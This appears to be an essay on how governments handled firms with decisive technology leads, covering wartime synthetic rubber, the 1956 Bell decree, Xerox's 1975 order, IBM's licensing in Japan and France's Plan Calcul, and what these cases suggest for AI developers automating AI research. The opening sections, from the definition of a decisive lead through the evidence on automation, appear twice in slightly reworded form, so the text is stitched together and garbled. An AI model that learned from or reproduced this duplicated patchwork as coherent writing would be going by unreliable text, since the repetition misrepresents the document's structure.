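# How governments have responded when one firm held a decisive technology lead, and what this predicts for AI

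## What counts as a decisive lead, and what governments can do about one

Governments have several times faced a company whose technology was so far ahead that other firms, and sometimes the state itself, had no substitute for it. They made some of these companies share their patents or give up whole divisions, took charge of the technology in other cases, and let many leaders keep everything they had. The problem has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because the leading developers are trying to automate AI research, and the first to succeed might pull far ahead of the others.

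A firm has a decisive lead when others depend on its technology and rivals cannot catch up within the time a government has to act. The Dutch company ASML comes close to this. It is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, so chipmakers cannot buy them elsewhere. Size, market share and popularity are not enough to establish a decisive lead. Walmart is enormous, but its rivals know how to run a supermarket. A firm with 90% of today's customers may still have a competitor that could build the same product by next year, and a popular product can go out of fashion.

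It is hard to define how long a lead must last to be decisive. The US Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case in 1982. If a lead had to last those thirteen years, hardly any would count as decisive, since somebody nearly always catches up. But if the worry is about something the leader could do in a few months, a lead of a few months is enough.

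### The available responses

Under compulsory licensing, a government orders a firm to let others use its inventions, free or at a set price. In 1956, the Bell System, then the US telephone monopoly, agreed to license its existing patents to nearly all American companies for free. Structural separation means splitting a firm into independent companies or barring it from a line of business. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Government control gives the state power over who may own, use, release or sell a technology, whether or not it owns the firm. Congress took that power over atomic energy in 1946, when it gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and banned private patents on atomic weapons. People writing about AI often discuss a milder version called soft nationalisation, in which the state gains increasing control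 over AI developers without owning them.

A government can also protect the leader. In 1919 the US Navy encouraged General Electric to buy out the British-owned company that dominated American radio, and the deal produced a national champion, the Radio Corporation of America. Or a government can do nothing, which is roughly how the IBM case ended.

### US monopoly law in outline

Many of the best-known cases are American, and American law allows a firm to hold a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids the conduct of monopolising. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the government must show that a firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court added that firms may charge monopoly prices and generally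 have no duty to help their rivals.

A dominant firm breaks the law by excluding rivals. One common form of exclusion is foreclosure, which means using control of one market or facility to shut rivals out of another. For example, Microsoft's dominance with Windows was lawful in itself, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2001 for using contracts and design choices to keep rival web browsers off Windows computers.

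Most government cases end in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the firm accepts binding duties without a full judgment against it. The firm avoids a ruling that private plaintiffs could use in their own lawsuits, and the government gets its remedy years sooner. But the remedy is limited to what the firm will accept, and no court decides whether the firm broke the law. A decree is therefore rather poor evidence of what a judge would have ordered, though it is good evidence of what the two sides could agree on.

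An AI developer that gets ahead by doing better research and keeps its best systems for its own use would not obviously have violated the Sherman Act. Lawyers could look for exclusionary conduct elsewhere, such as in exclusive deals for chips, but a government that objected to the lead itself would probably need powers from another statute.

### Why automated research might stretch a small lead

In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems. The degree of automation varies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, calls research "fully automated" only when AI systems run it from end to end. The report divides the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth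 trying.

An AI developer's lead could grow because systems that are good at research help build better systems, which speed up research further. A rival three months behind gets the same boost three months later, but by then the leader has made more progress than it used to make in three months. Whether the gap keeps widening depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on who has the compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

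The leader can also keep what it builds to itself. Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it. If the developer neither releases the weights nor sells access to the model, rivals have little to study. Fist and colleagues worry that the gap could widen between the models a leading company uses internally and those the public can get, concentrating economic power or an advantage in cyber operations in one firm. They call this risk speculative, and allow that full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, because compute runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns.

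METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) illustrates how much compute matters. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, built the model. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, humans concentrate on the rest, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is a twofold rise when AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold rise when it does 99%. But Kwa also assumes that research output depends on compute as well as labour, and gives labour a fairly small exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35. A hundredfold rise in labour therefore increases output only by a factor of about 1.6 to 5 if compute stays fixed. On these numbers, a developer with automated researchers but few chips would not pull far ahead of its competitors.

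But compute is growing. With compute and algorithms improving at current rates, the median run of Kwa's model passes 99% automation in late 2032 (mid-2032 in another passage), and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. People often cite the date as METR's estimate, which gives it too much authority. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, describes the inputs as educated guesses, and puts little weight on the exact year. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

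### How far automation has got

The companies talk about earlier dates. Fist and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, expect full automation by 2028, but the underlying statements are less definite. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI "may be" one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own.

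Many AI workers seem to take the prospect seriously. On 28 July 2026 they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI backed the idea in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it believes acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it. The signers presumably know things outsiders don't, but Fist and colleagues point out that the letter contains no specific justification for its premise that full automation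 is close.

There is some direct evidence. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled roughly every seven months. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models improved performance on one open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The result is impressive, but it covers only one problem and two researchers, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

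Surveys of staff are weaker still. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal well before full automation. This second objection seems more important to me than it may sound, because if METR is right, a government waiting for full automation would be watching for the wrong event.

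## What counts as a decisive lead, and what governments can do about one

Governments have several times faced a company whose technology was so far ahead that other firms, and sometimes the state itself, had no substitute for it. They made some of these companies share their patents or give up whole divisions, and in other cases they took control of the technology. Many leading companies kept everything they had. The problem has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because the leading developers are trying to get their systems to do AI research, and the first to succeed might pull away from the others.

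A firm has a decisive lead when others depend on its technology and rivals cannot catch up within the time a government has to act. The Dutch company ASML comes close. It is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips, so a customer who falls out with ASML has no other supplier. Size, market share and popularity are not enough on their own. Walmart is enormous, but its rivals also know how to run a supermarket. A popular product can go out of fashion, and a firm with 90% of the market may have a competitor who could build the same product by next year.

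How long a lead must last is the hardest part of the definition to settle. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the computer market, and it dropped the case in 1982. Hardly any lead would be decisive if it had to last those thirteen years, because somebody nearly always catches up. But if the worry is something the leader could do in a few months, a lead of a few months is enough.

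### The available responses

Compulsory licensing is a government order that a firm let others use its inventions, free or at a set price. In 1956, the Bell System, then the US telephone monopoly, agreed to license its existing patents to nearly all American companies for free. Structural separation means splitting a firm into independent companies or barring it from a line of business. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Government control is state power over who may own, use, release or sell a technology, whether or not the state owns the firm. Congress took that power over atomic energy in 1946, when it gave a federal commission ownership of fissionable material and banned private patents on atomic weapons. Writing about AI often discusses a milder version called soft nationalisation, in which the state gains increasing control over privately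 owned AI developers without taking ownership of them.

A government can also protect the leader. In 1919 the US Navy encouraged General Electric to buy out the British-owned company that dominated American radio, and the deal created a national champion, the Radio Corporation of America. A government can also do nothing, which is roughly how the IBM case ended.

### US monopoly law in outline

Many of the best-known cases are American. Holding a monopoly is legal in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids the act of monopolising. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the government must show that a firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept this power wilfully, rather than simply growing through a better product, business skill or luck. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court added that charging monopoly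 prices is also lawful and that firms generally have no duty to help their rivals.

A leading firm breaks the law by excluding rivals. One common form of exclusion is foreclosure, which means using control of one market or facility to shut rivals out of another. Microsoft, for example, was free to build Windows into the dominant operating system, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2001 over the contracts and design choices it had used to keep rival web browsers off Windows computers.

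Most government cases end in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the firm accepts binding duties without a full judgment against it. The firm avoids a ruling that private plaintiffs could use in their own lawsuits, and the government gets its remedy years sooner. But the firm has to agree to the remedy, and no court decides whether it broke the law. A decree is therefore rather poor evidence of what a judge would have ordered, though it is good evidence of what the two sides could agree on.

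An AI developer that gets ahead by doing better research and keeps its best systems for its own use would not obviously have violated the Sherman Act. Lawyers could look for exclusion elsewhere, such as in exclusive deals for chips, but a government that objected to the lead itself would probably need powers from another statute.

### Why automated research might stretch a small lead

In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems, and the degree of automation can vary. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, calls research "fully automated" only when AI systems run it from end to end. It divides the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

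An AI developer's lead may grow because systems that are good at research help it build better systems, which speed up its research further. A rival three months behind gets the same boost three months later, but by then the leader has made more progress than it used to make in three months. Whether the gap keeps widening depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on who has the compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

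The leader can also keep what it builds to itself. Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run it. A developer that releases no copy and sells no access leaves its rivals little to study. Fist and colleagues worry about a widening gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to the public, with economic power or an advantage in cyber operations increasingly concentrated in one firm. They call the risk speculative. They also allow that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, because compute runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns.

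METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) illustrates how much compute matters. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, built the model. In it, when AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, humans concentrate on the rest, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is a twofold gain when AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold gain when it does 99%. But Kwa assumes that research output depends on compute as well as labour, and gives labour a fairly small exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35. If compute stays fixed, a hundredfold gain in labour therefore raises output only by a factor of about 1.6 to 5. On these numbers, a developer with automated researchers but few chips would not pull far ahead of its competitors.

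But compute is growing. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the median run of Kwa's model passes 99% automation in late 2032 (mid-2032 in another passage), and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Fist and colleagues cite the date as METR's estimate, which makes it sound more authoritative than it is. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, describes its inputs as educated guesses, and puts little weight on the exact year. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

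### How far automation has got

The companies give earlier dates. Fist and colleagues report that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the foremost US developers, expect full automation by 2028, but the underlying statements are less definite. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company's target was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that his company "may be" one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own.

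Many of the people doing the work take the prospect seriously. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also backed the idea. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it believes that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it. The signers presumably know things that outsiders don't, but Fist and colleagues point out that the letter contains no specific justification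 for its premise that full automation is close.

There is some direct evidence. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled roughly every seven months. Fist and colleagues report that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar time budget improved it by 23%. The result is impressive, but it covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

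Surveys of staff are weaker still. Reviewing a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. More important for governments, METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before it was fully automated. If METR is right, a government that watches only for full automation could miss a large speedup that comes earlier.

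AI progress clearly sped up after September 2024, but the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, explains this well enough without any automated research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Record scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures.

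Whether AI progress accelerated for a second time in 2026 is disputed. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The trend Epoch had fitted to data from 1 September implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The new score is at the top of that range, which suggests an acceleration but doesn't establish one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had reported an Epoch score of 166 for that earlier model, but the November newsletter listed it at 169, so some of the apparent jump may come from a change in the scale.

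METR carried out an assessment inside Anthropic in October. According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

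### The gap between the leading developers

No developer holds a decisive lead today. When Hong (2026) reported on Epoch's tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models Epoch tried on its own work tasks met the standard it sets for employees. The previous generation was nearly as close. Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, but Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering. A newer comparison also shows no decisive lead. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

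Leads have also been short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Counting by model understates how long a company can stay in front. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held the record from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models, though Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of the first. Chinese developers are further back. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed just over four months earlier.

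Even so, others can come to depend on a leader, at least for a while and in one field. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it before any public release. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

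A public index also covers only the models that outsiders can test. Globaia notes that METR's October figure for Anthropic's rate of progress was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. If automated research produced a decisive lead, it would probably appear first in unreleased models.

All the kinds of evidence on how a government would respond have gaps. Historical cases are detailed, but historians favour the dramatic ones, and governments produce few records when they decide to leave a firm alone. Comparisons across cases have too few examples to separate one cause from another. Statistical studies of licensing and break-ups rely heavily on patent counts, which are only a loose measure of invention. The record of government dealings with AI developers in 2025 and 2026 is short and still changing. The results of models and exercises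 depend on their designers' assumptions.

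## Cases in which governments forced a leader to license its technology

When a government forces a firm to license a patent, the firm loses its right to stop others from using the invention. The invention is already public, because inventors have to describe it to get the patent. But the description usually leaves out know-how, the practical knowledge of the people who make the product, such as which impurities ruin a batch. Without that know-how, a rival with a licence may still be unable to make the product. American officials ran into this problem in 1942, when they urgently needed rubber.

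### Synthetic rubber, 1942

The German chemical cartel I.G. Farben led in synthetic rubber in the 1930s. It had developed Buna S, a rubber made from butadiene and styrene that can replace natural rubber in tyres. Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest company to come out of the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, had a minority share in Buna S. Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, traces that share to agreements the two firms made in the late 1920s. Standard promised to stay out of chemicals, and I.G. promised to stay out of oil, except in Germany. They also formed a joint company, Jasco, to develop processes for making chemicals from oil. Whichever firm invented a process took five-eighths of it, and the other took three-eighths.

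In practice Standard gave away more than it got. Its chemists invented a synthetic rubber, butyl, in 1937, and Standard sent I.G. the details, but I.G. needed its government's consent to send Buna technology to Standard. Frank Howard, the Standard executive who handled these dealings, wrote in a 1938 letter that all the company could do was "loyally to preserve the restrictions they have put upon us" (quoted in The New Republic's *Standard Oil Axis Ally*).

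After war broke out in Europe in September 1939, Standard and I.G. divided their joint patents. Standard received the Buna rights for the United States and for the British and French empires, while I.G. kept the know-how. According to O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, I.G. handed over the patents to keep them away from the Alien Property Custodian, the US official who seizes enemy property in wartime. In 1940 I.G. refused to tell Standard anything about the units it used to turn butadiene into rubber.

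So Standard owned the right to make Buna S in America but lacked much of the know-how to make it well. A chemist could learn from the patents which molecules to combine. Running a factory also meant getting the butadiene pure enough, which Solo says was a major problem throughout the war, and controlling the reaction at full scale. Tyre makers then had to mix the rubber with other ingredients, using formulas that companies kept secret and could not have patented. American engineers could work these things out, but it would take time.

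I.G. had shared some information. Its experts visited American tyre companies in 1938 and 1939 with test results and advice on mixing. At Nuremberg, an I.G. defendant testified that he and his colleagues had also informally given Standard some Buna know-how. In the transcript published by the Mazal Library, he admits that he denied this to a German official in 1942, when the truth could have got him into serious trouble. As a defendant, he had a reason to exaggerate his helpfulness, so it is hard to know how much Standard learned.

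Standard had tried to interest Washington in synthetic rubber before the crisis. In January 1940 it proposed a jointly owned company in which it would hold 51% of the common stock, and tyre makers and others would hold the rest. It dropped the idea three months later, ostensibly because it feared an antitrust suit. The United States still had very little synthetic rubber capacity when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and cut off supplies from Southeast Asia, the main source of natural rubber.

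Officials dealt with the patents almost at once. Time reported that on 19 December all the American owners pooled their synthetic rubber patents in a government corporation, the Rubber Reserve Company, largely because the Justice Department had nudged them. Thurman Arnold, who ran the department's Antitrust Division, also wanted to break Standard's ties with I.G. and open up the manufacture of synthetic rubber. Standard protested that a suit would disrupt its war work, and the War and Navy departments were making the same complaint about antitrust cases in general. President Roosevelt let Arnold proceed against Standard but agreed to suspend other antitrust investigations. Bernard Hollander, a lawyer who joined the Antitrust Division a few years after the war, described a moratorium that began on 20 March 1942, lasted until mid-1945 and held up about 25 cases.

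Standard signed a consent decree on 25 March, less than four months after Pearl Harbor. According to O'Keefe, the American companies had to cut all relations with I.G. The cartel's patents, including those on Buna and butyl, went to Jasco and a second joint company, along with the know-how for using them. During the war, they had to license the patents free to anyone who asked. Ten individual defendants pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid fines of $5,000 each. The day after Standard signed the decree, Arnold told a Senate committee that the agreement with I.G. was to blame for the rubber shortage, according to IPBiz (2005).

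The know-how clause was of limited use because a court in New Jersey could make American companies hand over what they knew, but the people who knew most about Buna were in Germany. Ownership of the Buna patents was also still in dispute. The Alien Property Custodian had seized them as I.G. property, and Standard still claimed them. Standard settled the matter in practice in 1943 by giving Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of the patents. Rubber Reserve could then give free licences to any company that cooperated in the war programme and licensed its own patents in return.

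Getting companies to share what they knew was harder. The four largest tyre makers and Standard exchanged information through a committee, which Solo thinks worked well enough for them. Makers of butadiene and styrene had to go through a technical adviser, who also worked part-time as a consultant to Rubber Reserve and as director of a research institute in Pittsburgh. A company could request specific data only if it already knew that another firm had them.

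The payment terms also gave butadiene producers a reason to keep using their own processes even when another firm's was better. The government covered each producer's costs and added a royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound, but a producer that adopted someone else's patented process had to share the royalty with the owner.

O'Keefe quotes a 1946 history that credits the programme's eventual success to its freedom from cartel restrictions. I doubt the decree deserves much of that credit, because the patents were already in the pool three months before it. In July 1942, with the decree in force, Arnold himself reported that finished plants at Goodyear and Goodrich could run at only 10% of capacity because they were short of butadiene. By then the country needed factories and raw materials, which the government had to pay for.

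### The Bell System, 1949 to 1956

The telephone case took far longer, and the military was on the company's side throughout. Bell's parent company, AT&T, controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, so Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. Bell Labs, the research arm, employed 6,000 people in 1950 and had invented the transistor three years earlier.

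The Justice Department sued in January 1949. It accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. Licensing was therefore not the government's most important demand.

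The Defense Department wanted to keep Bell intact. Bell Labs had helped give the Allies better radar in the Second World War, and Bell was now running the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In early 1952, during the Korean War, Bell got the lawsuit frozen with the department's support. After President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, Bell began lobbying to have the suit dismissed entirely.

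The new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, did not go that far, but he invited Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In June 1954 Bell submitted a list whose only major item was patent licensing at reasonable royalties. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, supported the company, telling Brownell in a memorandum that the loss of Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In December 1955 the Justice Department said it was ready to consider the kind of settlement Bell had proposed.

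Judge Thomas Meaney signed the decree on 24 January 1956, seven years and ten days after the government sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey later noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that nobody had testified and that the court had decided no question of fact or law. Meaney held a brief hearing and accepted the settlement as a satisfactory end to "this very, very vexatious problem", in the words of a court opinion reproduced by Hall Approved.

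Under the decree, Bell had to license its existing patents free to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had cross-licensing agreements with it. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting, companies that used the free patents had to offer to license their own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee. The decree also barred Bell from every business other than telecommunications.

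Bell gave up more than it had offered in 1954. The decree eliminated royalties on its old patents, which had been 1% to 6% of the sales price. But Bell kept Western Electric, and investors seem to have liked the settlement. Watzinger and colleagues find that AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to the market in early 1954, as Brownell and Bell's managers began discussing a settlement. The decree itself had no lasting effect on the share price.

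A House subcommittee investigated the decree and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the exclusive supplier to Bell's telephone companies. Stanley Barnes, who headed the Antitrust Division when the department settled, thought it was enough to confine Bell to a regulated business. The subcommittee was right about telephone equipment. Bell's operating companies kept refusing to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free and still have almost nobody to sell to. That problem continued for many years after the decree, and the government did not break up Bell until 1984.

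The government had sued to open the telephone equipment market, but most of the benefit went to companies in other industries. About 58% of the patents had their main application outside telecommunications, in fields such as electronics and industrial machinery, where Bell did not control the customers. Watzinger and colleagues find that invention building on Bell's patents increased in those industries but not in telephone equipment.

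Bell had started licensing the transistor, its most valuable invention, before the decree. In April 1952, while the suit was pending, it held a symposium for companies that had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell's engineers spent several days teaching them how to make transistors, and the visitors toured a Western Electric factory, so they got know-how as well as patent rights. According to Time's *Giant of the Midgets*, the first Japanese licence went to the small firm that became Sony, after its founder, Masaru Ibuka, took his own laboratory samples to the United States.

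Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later described the 1949 suit as one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. He linked Bell's liberal licensing to some of its best people leaving. Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, started a company in Palo Alto. Both men took with them a great deal of knowledge that was not in any patent.

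It is hard to say how much the suit influenced Bell's decision to license the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that the suit made the transistor spread faster, and Bell had a motive to look generous while on trial for refusing licences. But Bell also stood to gain from its licensees' improvements, and its military customers wanted a reliable supply of transistors, so it might have licensed the device fairly widely anyway.

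### Xerox, 1972 to 1975

Xerox created the market for plain-paper copiers and took about 95% of its revenue in 1971. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Xerox Corp* notes that 25 companies sold office copiers of some kind, but only a few had products that could compete directly. Xerox held more than 2,000 patents. It had tried to acquire every patent relevant to office copiers and to replace expiring ones with near equivalents. Its licences limited the manufacture and sale of the more desirable machines. When IBM introduced its first plain-paper copier in 1970, Xerox immediately sued for infringement, and ProMarket says the legal battle lasted several years.

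In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, filed a complaint accusing Xerox of monopolising the market through its patents and pricing. The complaint also covered Xerox's practice of leasing its machines instead of selling them, and its discounts for customers who leased several, according to LexPlug's *In the Matter of Xerox Corp*. Xerox does not seem to have had a protector inside the government, as Bell had at the Pentagon.

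F.M. Scherer, a senior FTC official, wanted Xerox's market share "significantly diminished" within several years, according to *How Xerox Lost Half its Market Share in 1972*, a trade-forum post by jim (2021). This aim was more ambitious than stopping particular bad practices, and it gave the FTC a fairly simple way to tell whether the remedy had worked.

Xerox settled in 1975, about three years after the complaint. The order required it to license all its copier patents, domestic and foreign, to anyone who wanted them. A licensee could have any three patents for free and the others on terms fixed in the order. The order was broader than the wartime rubber decree in that it did not expire with an emergency. It also let foreign competitors license an American company's foreign patents, which the FTC apparently found acceptable for the sake of more competition at home.

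The competitors that benefited most from the order were largely Japanese, including Canon, Toshiba and Sharp. They already made cameras or electronics and employed engineers who could read a copier patent and design a machine from it. Canon had developed its own plain-paper process before the order.

Xerox's market share fell a long way, but the available figures differ on how far. RTM World's *How Xerox Lost Half its Market Share* puts its worldwide share at about 84% before the order, so losing half would have left it with roughly 42%. LittleSis repeats a claim that Xerox's share of the American market fell from nearly 100% to less than 14% within four years. Both figures could be right if the lower one counts newly placed machines, many of them small and cheap, while the higher one counts revenue. I don't know what each figure measures, so I would trust only the direction of the change.

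The order was one of several causes. IBM had entered the market without a licence, some of Xerox's early patents were expiring, and the Japanese firms were good at making the small copiers that Xerox had neglected. Still, patents seem to have been the main thing keeping rivals out, which made licensing a sensible remedy. A new study, summarised in Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), concludes that such orders can promote invention when patents are the main barrier and the entrants are well placed to use the technology. Unlike Bell, Xerox did not own its customers, so a rival with a decent copier could sell it to them.

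### IBM in Japan, 1956 to 1960

Japan obtained licences from IBM without accusing it of wrongdoing. IBM owned about 5,000 computer patents in Japan and abroad, and dozens were important enough to hinder Japanese companies, which had been developing computers since the early 1950s. IBM had settled a US antitrust case in January 1956, partly by agreeing to license its patents without discrimination. But it was unwilling to license its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers.

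The Japanese government had leverage over IBM because it controlled foreign exchange. A 1949 law prevented IBM's Japanese subsidiary from sending patent and technical fees to its parent company for the machines it sold. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), IBM Japan planned a technical cooperation agreement with its parent in 1956 so that it could pay royalties under a different law. The agreement needed government approval. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to build up a domestic computer industry, and the government would not approve the agreement unconditionally while IBM withheld its patents.

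MITI opened negotiations with IBM in April 1960 and secured access to its patents by the end of October. It accepted IBM's counterproposal in full because, according to Shimamoto (2021) in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, long negotiations might have kept Japanese manufacturers from starting production. By November eight companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had initialled agreements. They could use IBM's current and future patents for five years, at a royalty of 5% on systems and machines and 1% on components. The government approved IBM Japan's own agreement in December.

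IBM also agreed to delay making computers in Japan for two years, so local production of its popular 1401 did not begin until 1963. In return, it could take its profits out of Japan and keep full ownership of its subsidiary. IBM probably did better under this deal than Bell or Xerox did under their decrees, since it collected royalties from its new competitors and gained the market access it wanted.

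IBM's patent licenses allowed the Japanese firms to build computers but did not make them equal to IBM. Shimamoto writes that there was still an obvious gap between Japanese and foreign machines, and between 1961 and 1964 many of the manufacturers arranged to bring in technology from IBM's American competitors to learn how to build better computers.

The Japanese manufacturers also needed a way to finance their computers. IBM rented out its machines, which required spending a lot on each one and recovering the money slowly. In August 1961 MITI and seven manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), which bought domestic machines and rented them to users. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC)*, this was very helpful to manufacturers that were struggling just to fund development. MITI also obstructed imports of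 the IBM 1401, and public institutions gave priority to Japanese machines.

MITI had originally wanted one state-sponsored company to develop, make and sell all the computers, which was attractive because the Finance Ministry was reluctant to subsidise several firms. The manufacturers refused to give up control of their businesses, so MITI left them to compete in production. They also bore the cost of their mistakes, because a manufacturer had to buy back its machine from JECC at the remaining book value when the rental ended. From 1968 onward, Japanese computers led foreign ones in the domestic market in both sales and machines installed.

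France faced the same American leader and tried to build a rival. Under Plan Calcul, launched in 1966, de Gaulle's government supported a single national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). General Electric had by then taken over Bull, the leading French computer company, and Washington had blocked exports of the most powerful American computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. A patent licence would not have removed the export block, since France needed the computer itself.

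*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, argues that the French government had hoped to create an ordinary commercial industry. Instead, the government became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. After nearly nine years, *Time* reported, France gave up and approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the Paris subsidiary of an American computer maker.

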